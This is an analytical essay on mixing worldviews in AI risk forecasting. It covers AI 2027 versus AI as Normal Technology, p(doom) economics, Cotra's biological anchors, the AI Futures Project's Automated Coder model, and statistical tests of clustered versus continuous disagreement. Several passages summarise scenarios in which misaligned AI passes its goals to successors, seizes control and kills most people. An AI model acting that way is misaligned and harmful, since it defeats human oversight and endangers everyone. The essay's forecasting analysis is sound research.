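Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay with the same title as their current newsletter. *AI 2027* assumes that AI that automates AI research will speed up its own improvement. Lifland describes the rest of the scenario in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, from August 2026. By early 2026, AI makes AI software progress 1.5 times faster than humans alone would. AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later.

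The fast takeoff and much of the difficulty of alignment follow from the premise. Since AI does the research, it builds its own successors and can give them its own goals. China has stolen the leading American company's model, so the company has only a few months' lead to check for problems. In one ending, it keeps racing, and by 2030 misaligned AI controls almost everything and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down slightly, switches to a safer method and succeeds at alignment.

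The scenario is one of many stories that fit the worldview. Lifland recalls that the authors gave the specific goals they chose for the AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They also disagree about dates. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. In November 2025, their median dates for it were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for co-author Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A mixture should therefore represent the worldview as a distribution that includes a range of dates and both endings.

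Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that technology affects society when people deploy it, long after someone first develops it. They divide the process into four stages: developers improve a model's capabilities, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organizations and laws change to suit. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

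According to AI as Normal Technology, this is why the economic impact will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Many of the obstacles lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject a fast takeoff and barely discuss self-improvement. They also argue that developers can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They say disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 should not have won them converts, because they never claimed that capabilities would stop improving. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly building better versions of itself.

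The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this disagreement "paradigmatic". The authors expect that a loop of self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and that it will make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reply mostly fails to address their arguments.

The two groups still agree on a good deal. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from November 2025, they agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it within the next decade. They also agree on these points:

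- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI may by 2027 or 2028 match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks.
- Alignment is unsolved, and current AI should not control critical systems on its own.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvements in AI that companies keep secret.

These agreements narrow down where a mixture would be useful. The joint essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Where the worldviews agree on a quantity, the gap in the covariance formula is zero, and a forecaster can use one distribution for both. The two groups even agree about what would follow if strong AGI arrived within a decade, since Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed. They disagree about whether it can arrive that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think building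 it would require slow feedback from the real world, while *AI 2027* argues that automated research could get there much faster.

### Sets of probabilities in an economic model

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much risk from AI a society should accept. They mention in a footnote, citing Field's survey, that experts fall into two camps, but they do not build a mixture of the two. Instead, they illustrate published risk estimates with nine sets of four probabilities:

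- *p*₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a given period.
- *p*₂ is the probability that it then takes over key decisions.
- *p*₃ is the probability that its goals are misaligned from the start.
- *p*₄ is the probability that, if its goals are aligned at first, it fails to correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

The probability of catastrophe is *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄. Growiec and Prettner chose the values themselves, so the sets are not evidence of what anyone believes. But they show that very different beliefs can give similar risk estimates, since three of the nine sets give a risk of 15% to 20%.

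For example, one person might put arrival and takeover at 95% each, and initial misalignment and later failure at 10% each. Another might put arrival at 50%, takeover at 40%, initial misalignment at 80% and later failure at 30%. Both would get a risk of about 17%. They disagree about every step, but a mixture of their worldviews would not have two separate peaks for the risk, and a modeler who recorded only their risk estimates would miss the disagreement.

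Growiec and Prettner also work out what share of its consumption a society should give up every year to remove the risk. In one version, AI has already taken over, the economy grows 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%. If *p*₃ and *p*₄ are both 10%, the share is 93.9%. If they are both 1%, in line with LeCun's low estimate, it is 24.9%. Weighting the two cases equally in the same model would give about 79%, well above the midpoint of 59%, because the model averages the expected losses before converting them into a share of consumption.

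### Choosing the worldviews

A mixture depends heavily on who chooses its worldviews. A forecaster who used only Yudkowsky's and Christiano's would leave out Narayanan and Kapoor's. *AI 2027* doesn't fit neatly on either side of the earlier debate, because it predicts continuous progress, as Christiano does, but also a takeoff of about a year. Forecasters tend to know the worldviews with prominent defenders and well-written scenarios, but neither makes a worldview more probable.

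The choice of worldviews can change the estimate considerably. In the three-step example, suppose the forecaster moves half of the optimistic worldview's weight to an intermediate one that implies a 10% risk. The overall risk rises from 10.9% to 14.5%, although the pessimistic worldview and its weight stay the same.

The weights must also add up to 1, so anything outside the chosen worldviews gets no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what will follow the world they describe. A forecaster can add a catch-all worldview for possibilities that nobody has thought of, but it has no premise from which to derive timelines or a risk estimate, so any figures for it are guesses.

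Even the chosen worldviews may not supply the numbers the formula requires. The *AI 2027* team has pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world in 2035 or 2045. They reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that such forecasts are meaningful only within the other side's worldview, and that people and institutions can still bring about radically different futures. A modeler who wants to include their view has to invent a distribution that Narayanan and Kapoor might reject.

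Many people also accept only part of a worldview. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff and is seriously concerned about alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so someone can coherently accept one and reject the other. Their economic argument has been especially popular with people responsible for AI strategy in industry. This weakens their warning about mixing pieces of different worldviews.

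The latent class model allows mixed outcomes. In the three-step example, the probability that takeoff is fast but alignment succeeds is 11.5%, slightly more than the probability of catastrophe. But the model leaves out people who are pessimistic about some steps and optimistic about others. Someone with the pessimistic figures for timelines and takeoff but the optimistic figure for alignment would estimate the risk at 7.2%, and someone with the reverse combination would estimate it at 7%.

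Suppose the forecaster gives each of these two hybrids a weight of 0.1 and reduces the weights of the pessimistic and optimistic worldviews to 0.1 and 0.7. The average probability for each step stays the same, but the overall risk falls from 10.9% to 7.2%. Allowing every combination of the two positions on the three questions would take eight worldviews. If the forecaster set the weights as though people's positions on the three questions were unrelated, the overall risk would be 4.1%, the same as multiplying the averages.

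## Mixtures of hypotheses in compute-based AI timeline models

The best-known mixture in AI forecasting covers only timelines. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI model. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra made six estimates inspired by biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight. Six years of data are now available to check the forecast, and its largest error had little to do with the anchors.

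Earlier forecasters relied on a single comparison between the speed of computers and the number of operations per second in a human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this comparison in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Cotra used a mixture of hypotheses to avoid depending on one such guess.

### The six biological anchors

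Cotra's calculation goes as follows:

1. For each anchor, write down a probability distribution for the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.
2. Weight the distributions and add them together.
3. Forecast how quickly better algorithms will reduce the requirement, how quickly computing will get cheaper, and how much developers will spend on their largest training run.
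4. For each year, work out the probability that the computation a developer can afford is enough.

The anchors differ in what counts as the "training" of a human brain. The lifetime anchor is based on the number of operations a brain performs between birth and age 32. Cotra thought this number was too low and adjusted it upward. The evolution anchor is based on the number of operations performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. To estimate it, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the processing power of a nematode worm.

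The three neural network anchors estimate how much training an artificial network with roughly the brain's processing power would need. That depends on the "effective horizon length", which Epoch AI defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system makes it better or worse. The effect of a change is clear almost at once in a network that predicts the next word, but might take months to show in one that runs a company. With everything else fixed, a horizon 1,000 times longer requires 1,000 times more computation. Cotra considered horizons from one second of experience to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and divided them into short, medium and long.

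The genome anchor also assumes the brain's processing power, but gives the network only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median operations needed, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
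| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of the above far too low | none given | 10% |

For comparison, training GPT-3, a leading AI model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. Some summaries swap the weights of the short and long horizons.

Cotra averaged the probabilities under the separate anchors, not the amounts of computation. The weighted arithmetic mean of the anchors' medians would be about 10^40 operations, and nearly all of that would come from the evolution anchor, even with a weight of 10%.

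Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the overall result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra reserved the last 10% of the weight for worlds in which the required computation stays out of reach, which lowers all three figures. The figure for 2100, more precisely about 78%, would have been about 87% without it. Cotra reserved no similar share for the possibility that all six anchors were far too high.

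### Rival hypotheses or one guess spread out

A weight in a mixture is supposed to be the probability that a hypothesis is true, but it is hard to say what it would mean for some of the anchors to be true. The three neural network anchors, which together have 65% of the weight, amount to one hypothesis with an unknown horizon length, because the boundary between a medium horizon and a long one is arbitrary. Cotra could have used a single distribution for horizon length and obtained much the same answer.

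The lifetime and evolution anchors look more like the ends of a range. The lifetime anchor assumes that developers can build an AI that learns about as efficiently as a child, while the evolution anchor assumes that they have to repeat most of the search that produced the child's brain. The blog Cold Takes concludes that, however the anchors are weighted, even the high-end estimates would probably become affordable this century at Cotra's growth rates.

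The anchors could also be parts of a single process. Training one network resembles a lifetime of learning, and researchers' search for a good design resembles evolution, so the total compute would be that of one training run multiplied by the number of designs they have to try. One commenter on Cotra's draft guessed that 10 to 100 attempts at brain-like learning would be enough, which is only one or two orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave 5% weight. Another commenter estimated that this change alone would bring the median forward to about 2035. Changing the mixture's weights cannot produce this hypothesis, because the hypothesis multiplies two quantities that the mixture treats as alternatives.

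Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". One objection was that the brain's computation has no known connection to the computation AI needs. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant, because if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, people looking for better ones would probably find them before then.

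On this second argument, transformative AI arrives if either existing methods or a new one succeeds. Suppose that existing methods have a 50% chance of succeeding by 2052, and that a new method independently has a 30% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. None of Cotra's six anchors includes the new method, so they would all give too low a probability by 2052 for the same reason. Cotra had conceded something similar, writing that the model probably gave too little probability to later dates because the field would find other ways to reach transformative AI. But Cotra also thought that it gave too much to early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation.

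### The error that every anchor shared

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Alexander gives Cotra credit for predicting that AI would improve mainly through more computation, at a time when many people doubted it. But a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to Alexander, who put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. (Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022.)

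According to Astral Codex Ten, the strange anchors distorted the model's estimates little because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled. The medium-horizon anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, falls near the middle of the mixture, and keeping only that anchor barely changes the estimates. The table of anchors is consistent with this, since the weighted average of the exponents is about 34.6, or 4 × 10^34 operations, and the medium-horizon median is 3 × 10^34. The other anchors matter for the extremes, since most of the early probability comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

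The large error was in how fast effective compute, or computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow. Alexander relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the observed factor was 10.7.

The time needed to reach a requirement *C* from a starting level *C*₀, if effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, is

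years = log(*C*/*C*₀) / log(*g*)

So a gap of ten orders of magnitude takes 10/log₁₀(3.6), or 18.0 years, to close at the assumed rate, and 10/log₁₀(10.7), or 9.7 years, at the observed one. The same formula gives these times for each anchor's median, starting from GPT-3 in 2020:

| Anchor | Gap in orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6x | Years at 10.7x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 8 to 9 | 14 to 16 | 8 to 9 |
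| Genome | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 11.5 | 21 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 18 | 32 | 17 |

These times are shorter than Cotra's own because Cotra expected growth to slow as the early surge in spending ended and algorithms approached a limit, but they show how the error affected the forecast. Using the wrong rate makes the wait under every anchor 1.85 times too long, whatever the anchor's weight. For the medium-horizon anchor, this adds about nine and a half years. The weighted standard deviation of the six medians is about 3.4 orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to only six years at the assumed rate. The error in the growth rate therefore mattered more than the differences between the medians, even though the rate was almost the same for every anchor.

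A mixture protects a forecaster only against errors on which its components differ. If the evolution anchor is absurd, the other five limit the harm, but if all six rely on the same mistaken growth rate, neither reweighting them nor adding a seventh anchor with that rate would correct the error. At the slower rate, Cotra could have reached the right date, a median wait of 11 years, only by putting most of the weight on a requirement of about 10^29 operations, close to the lifetime anchor, so that a mistaken requirement offset the mistaken growth rate.

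Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra and Davidson assumed it would make each operation about 30% more useful every year, but the actual figure was about 200%. This accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7 on a log scale. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. They also didn't account for training runs getting longer, which added to the growth in computation.

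Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can improve results on a narrow, well-defined test more easily than a transformative model that nobody has built. For the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two years.

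That adjustment was in the wrong direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, because researchers have already made the obvious improvements on the easy ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then. But the adjustment explains only part of the error. Even with the original 16 months, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, and a gap of ten orders of magnitude would have taken 15 years to close.

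Cotra had warned in the report that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that she expected many readers to change the assumption. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this warning in an early critique, complaining that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs and that Cotra had spent time on the wrong ones. Nostalgebraist mainly criticized the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

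Two years after the report, the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a distribution for the computation required, but single values for the rates at which computing got cheaper and algorithms improved. He pointed out that a forecaster could mix over these rates as well as over the anchors.

Including the faster rate would have made early dates much more probable. Suppose for simplicity that each anchor's requirement is exactly its median. At 3.6x, only the lifetime anchor comes within reach in 12 years, so the probability of transformative AI by 2032 is 5%. At 10.7x, the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors do too, and the probability is 65%. A forecaster in 2020 who was unsure of the rate and gave the faster one a weight of only 20% would have put the probability at 17% rather than 5%.

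### The case that the anchors were never sound

Alexander is unsure whether the high and low anchors cancelled out because the model worked as intended or by luck. A critic on LessWrong answered that it was luck at best. The critic accepts two reasons for averaging estimates. One is that several methods may measure the same thing with different errors, as when researchers estimate the benefits of malaria nets both from population studies and from the number of nets in use. The other is that the answer may depend on an unknown cause, and each estimate assumes a different one. Cotra's anchors are of the second kind, and averaging them is useful only if the person who chose them understood the problem well enough to include sensible candidates.

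The critic faults Cotra's evolution anchor because most of its computation comes from nematodes, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how much computation AI needs. In the critic's view, this is still a problem even if other errors cancel it out. If an economist's forecast of next year's growth included both the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens with advanced technology, the average might look reasonable, but nobody should trust even the middle of the distribution.

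The critic is right that a sensible average is weak evidence for the method that produced it. But the error in this case is easy to trace, and little of it came from the worms. With the observed growth rate, the medium-horizon anchor's median comes within reach in 2031. Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's model, which doesn't use Cotra's mixture of anchors, and got AGI in 2030. The critic's complaint applies better to the growth assumptions, because Cotra based a decisive number on one study of image classifiers and then adjusted it by judgment.

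Alexander and the critic also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has appeared. Since 2024, developers have improved AI by letting it use more computation while it answers, an approach often called test-time compute. The critic thinks this explains much of the recent speed-up and is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander thinks it is too small to affect a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter supports Alexander, arguing that long answers soon cost more than paying a person to do the work. Neither side disputes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI well before the 2050s. Alexander thinks he was right because existing methods succeeded quickly, which was the other of the two possibilities.

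### Three anchors for automated coding

The AI Futures Project's model uses the same basic calculation without the biology, estimating how much effective compute an AI milestone needs and then forecasting when developers will have it. The milestone, which the group calls the Automated Coder, is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, describes three ways the model sets the compute requirement.

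The oldest anchor uses METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The AI Futures Project now sees two serious weaknesses in this anchor. No one knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the trend will accelerate as AI improves. One commenter on an earlier version noted that changing the acceleration parameter could move the milestone's predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

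Another anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. For a simple version, Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model allows the doubling time to shorten as AI automates more of the work, so its dates are earlier.

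Current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considers this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average answer in an Anthropic staff survey was 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 today would give a date of September 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 would give spring 2030.

The third anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. The group extrapolates this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure but also depends on profit margins and on how much computation a company sets aside for customers. Readers of the update at the AI Futures Project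 also objected that competition could hold revenue down while AI improves, and that deals in which suppliers finance their own customers could raise revenue when AI has not improved.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, who developed the model, give uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of the level an Automated Coder would require. Kokotajlo gives uplift 49.9%, and time horizon and revenue together the rest, according to figures a reader quoted from the model's website.

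The authors then adjust the model's output by judgment, and their final forecasts are much further apart than the anchors:

| Author | 10% chance of Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland chose later dates than the model's, partly because the model may contain unnoticed mistakes and partly because training data may run short. Halstead thought the model's probabilities for an Automated Coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%. That is roughly equivalent to giving 11% to 14% of the weight to a world in which no Automated Coder arrives by those dates.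 Like Cotra's last 10%, the reduction is an attempt to cover errors that all the anchors might share.

### Whether agreement between the anchors is confirmation

The three anchors gave very similar dates, which surprised the authors. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. He described the anchors as independent and said the parameters were guesses made without working out the answers in advance. The comparison with the pace of *AI 2027* also gave a similar date, between mid-2027 and early 2028.

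Agreement means something different here than in Cotra's model, where at most one anchor can give the right amount of computation. Time horizon, uplift and revenue can all be right, since they are three ways of estimating how far AI is from the same milestone. Kokotajlo's reasoning therefore fits the critic's first reason for averaging, that the estimates measure the same thing with different errors. A mixture does not capture this, because mixing three identical distributions gives the same distribution, no narrower than before. Kokotajlo therefore had to add the extra confidence by hand.

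How much confidence to add depends on whether the errors are independent. If three estimates each have a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ√((1 + 2ρ)/3)

This is 58% of σ if the errors are independent and 93% if their correlation is 0.8, in which case the second and third estimates add almost nothing.

There are good reasons to expect a high correlation. The anchors set only the capability level an Automated Coder requires, while the same forecast of effective compute determines when AI will reach it. An error in that forecast would move all three dates in the same direction, as it did with Cotra's anchors. The same people also chose the numbers for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from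 the simple uplift model before settling on uplift parameters. Some of the revenue comes from companies paying for coding tools, so revenue and uplift partly reflect the same improvement. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence therefore seems about right.

An early test of the model came in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster in November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three authors' distributions, gave less than a 4% probability to a speed-up of that size by November. A mixture's probability can't be lower than one component's probability multiplied by its weight. So if the uplift anchor had about half of Kokotajlo's weight, it gave the observed speed-up a probability of less than about 8%, even though it was the anchor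 most directly concerned with how much AI helps. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion. All of the authors moved their forecasts earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges one anchor, the time horizon, rather than all of them. It compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, the time-horizon anchor is unreliable, but a forecaster who also uses uplift and revenue has some protection against that error.

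Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a later step in the model, which treats getting from superhuman AI research to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything as one more research problem. Many people with long timelines expect this step to take much longer, because AI would need slow-to-collect data from outside AI research. The three anchors have no bearing on how long this step takes, so their agreement about the Automated Coder is no reason to be more confident about what follows it.

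The same problem can affect a mixture of whole worldviews. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so a forecaster mixing their worldviews could have used the same distribution for both until then. A year later, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli thinks that is too high. But if Lifland and colleagues are right, the forecaster's mistake would be where the two worldviews agreed, and no choice of weights could have prevented it.

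## Third view: disagreement is continuous, and clusters are forced on it

The continuous view treats worldviews about AI as slices of a single range, like Cotra's short, medium and long horizons. People are more or less worried about AI, just as they are more or less tall, and "pessimistic" and "optimistic" name the two ends of the scale. The best argument for this view is that it explains why beliefs go together without assuming a gap between camps. Psychologists who looked for such gaps in attitudes and personality rarely found them, and some methods for finding groups can produce them from data that contain none.

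### One scale behind many beliefs

Statisticians usually write this kind of model in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for 50%, 2.2 for 90%, −2.2 for 10% and −4.6 for 1%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding to them never produces a probability above 100%. The one-factor model is

log-odds of *p*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that person *i* gives to claim *j*. The constant *a*ⱼ is higher for claims that people generally find more probable. θᵢ is the person's position on the scale, or latent factor, and the loading λⱼ is how strongly that position affects belief in the claim. The last term, εᵢⱼ, is noise: everything else that affects this person's opinion of this claim.

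If the noise is independent, the covariance between two beliefs is the product of their loadings times the variance of θ. θ could be Heninger's "general factor of doom", but it could equally be a person's opinion about how intelligence works.

A mixture of two worldviews is the special case in which θ has only two possible values. In the three-step example, let θ be 0 for the optimistic worldview and 1 for the pessimistic one. The optimistic log-odds are then the constants, and the differences between the worldviews are the loadings. Without noise, the same numbers also give the beliefs of someone halfway between:

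| Step | Constant | Loading | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 0 | 2.20 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Takeoff too fast to correct mistakes | −1.39 | 2.77 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Alignment fails | −2.20 | 3.04 | 10% | 34% | 70% |
| Product | | | 1% | 12.7% | 50.4% |

There is nothing incoherent about the person in the middle, but the mixture gives that position no weight.

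The formula can also describe one forecaster's uncertainty, with θ as the unknown position of the truth. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give θ a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the forecaster replaces the two points with a normal curve that has the same mean and standard deviation, the average probabilities of the three steps rise only slightly, from 58%, 32% and 22% to 59.3%, 33.9% and 22.3%. The overall risk falls from 10.9% to 8.8%, still about twice the 4.5% that comes from multiplying the new averages. So a shared cause raises the risk whether or not there are camps. The curve puts about two thirds of its weight on positions that imply a risk between 1% and 50.4%, where the two-point mixture put none.

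### Why two peaks do not prove two groups

A graph of people's risk estimates can have two peaks even if their log-odds follow a single normal curve, because percentages compress the ends of the log-odds scale. An increase of 0.7 in log-odds moves an estimate from 50% to 67%, but only from 98% to 99%. Estimates spread evenly in log-odds therefore pile up near 0% and 100%.

To find out when this creates two peaks, let *y* be the log-odds and suppose that it follows a normal curve with mean 0 and variance σ². The density of *p* is the normal density multiplied by the rate at which *y* changes with *p*, which is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)):

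f(*p*) = [1/(σ√(2π))] × e^(−*y*²/(2σ²)) × 1/(*p*(1 − *p*))

The peaks of f are also the peaks of its logarithm:

ln f = constant − *y*²/(2σ²) − ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*)

Since *p* changes with *y* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), the slope of ln f with respect to *y* is

2*p* − 1 − *y*/σ²

A peak or a dip requires this slope to be zero, so 2*p* − 1 = *y*/σ². One solution is always *y* = 0, where *p* is 50%. As *y* increases from zero, 2*p* − 1 follows a curve that has a slope of ½ at zero and then flattens, while *y*/σ² is a straight line with a slope of 1/σ². If the line is at least as steep as the curve at zero, they meet only there, and the density has one peak at 50%. If 1/σ² is less than ½, which means σ² > 2, the curve is initially above the line. The density then rises on both sides of 50% until the line meets the curve again, which gives two peaks with a dip between them.

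With a standard deviation of 2, for example, about two thirds of people have estimates between 12% and 88%. The density peaks at about 2% and 98%, where it is about 1.9 times as high as at 50%. Someone looking at the graph could easily see two camps, but plotting the same answers in log-odds would show a single peak.

The threshold is higher when the curve is not centered on 50%. With a median of 5%, as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the curve produces two peaks only if its variance is more than about 6.4. A normal curve with that median and a variance of about 5.9, which is too low for two peaks, reproduces the survey's mean of 16.2%.

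### Classes and factors with the same covariances

Correlations between beliefs alone also cannot show whether disagreement is clustered or continuous. *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (Molenaar and von Eye, 1994) explains that a model with *k* latent classes and a model with *k* − 1 latent factors can produce exactly the same covariances.

Each class has an average answer to every question, so it can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per question. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, so *k* points never need more than *k* − 1 dimensions. If answers are independent within each class, all the covariance between questions comes from the differences between these points, and *k* − 1 factors are enough to reproduce it.

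In the three-step example, the worldviews' probabilities differ by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Multiplying these gaps by √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 gives loadings of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24 for a factor with a variance of 1. This version applies the factor to the probabilities rather than the log-odds. The covariance between the first two steps is 0.16 × 0.24 = 0.0384, the same as in the two-worldview model. Conversely, dividing a factor's loadings by 0.4 gives the gaps between two worldviews with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

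The full pattern of answers contains more information than the covariances. Two well-separated classes leave few people in the middle, while a normally distributed scale puts most people there. In a 2006 study, Lubke and Neale simulated data from models with classes, factors or both, then compared how well each kind of model fitted. The comparison usually identified the right kind, but success depended on how far apart the classes were and how many people each contained. They also found that fitting only latent class models could produce too many classes when the real cause was a continuous factor. An analyst who counts worldviews without also fitting a scale cannot test whether disagreement is continuous.

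### Classes that come from skewed data

Bauer and Curran showed in 2003 that a mixture model can find two classes in data from a single population if the data are skewed. The usual model builds its classes from normal curves, which are symmetrical, so one curve cannot fit a distribution with a long tail on one side. Adding a second curve to cover the tail improves the fit, and the standard tests then favor two classes.

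Researchers use mixtures both to find real subgroups and to approximate oddly shaped distributions. According to *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, they use the same tests to choose the number of classes in both cases, although only real subgroups deserve names. The classes can also depend on the choice of units. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* fitted mixtures to changes in people's body mass index, then repeated the analysis with the logarithm of the index, which is less skewed. The largest class had a similar trajectory, though its share fell from 88% of people to 75%, and the smaller classes changed.

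Risk estimates could easily produce a spurious class, because many people give low figures and a few give very high ones. A mixture of normal curves fitted to the percentages would probably put the high estimates in a separate "pessimistic" class. If that class disappeared when the analyst switched to log-odds, it would have been an artifact of the scale. The size of the class would be weaker evidence. *Nonnormality and a Small Latent Class in Growth Mixture Modeling* reports that spurious classes tend to be very small, but a real minority of very worried people would also be small.

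### Tests of categories against scales

Taxometric analysis is a set of methods for testing whether a scale or a pair of categories better explains a set of answers. The psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues developed it, at first to test whether vulnerability to schizophrenia was a distinct category. One method ranks people by their answer to one question, then splits the ranking at successive points. At each split, it compares the average answer to a second question among the people above and below. The difference is greatest when the split falls between two real groups, so a graph of the differences has a hump if such groups exist and no hump if people vary along a scale without a boundary.

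Researchers used to judge these graphs by eye. Since 2007 they have increasingly simulated two comparison datasets, one with categories and one with a scale, and calculated which dataset's graph is closer to the graph of the real data. The result is an index from 0 to 1. Values below 0.45 support a scale, values above 0.55 support categories, and values in between are ambiguous.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) collected 317 findings that used the index. About 76% favored a scale, 17% favored categories and the rest were ambiguous. Of 185 findings from studies that did not use the index, 58% favored categories. After controlling for subject matter, studies that used the index were 4.88 times as likely to favor a scale. Many of the earlier categories were therefore probably spurious.

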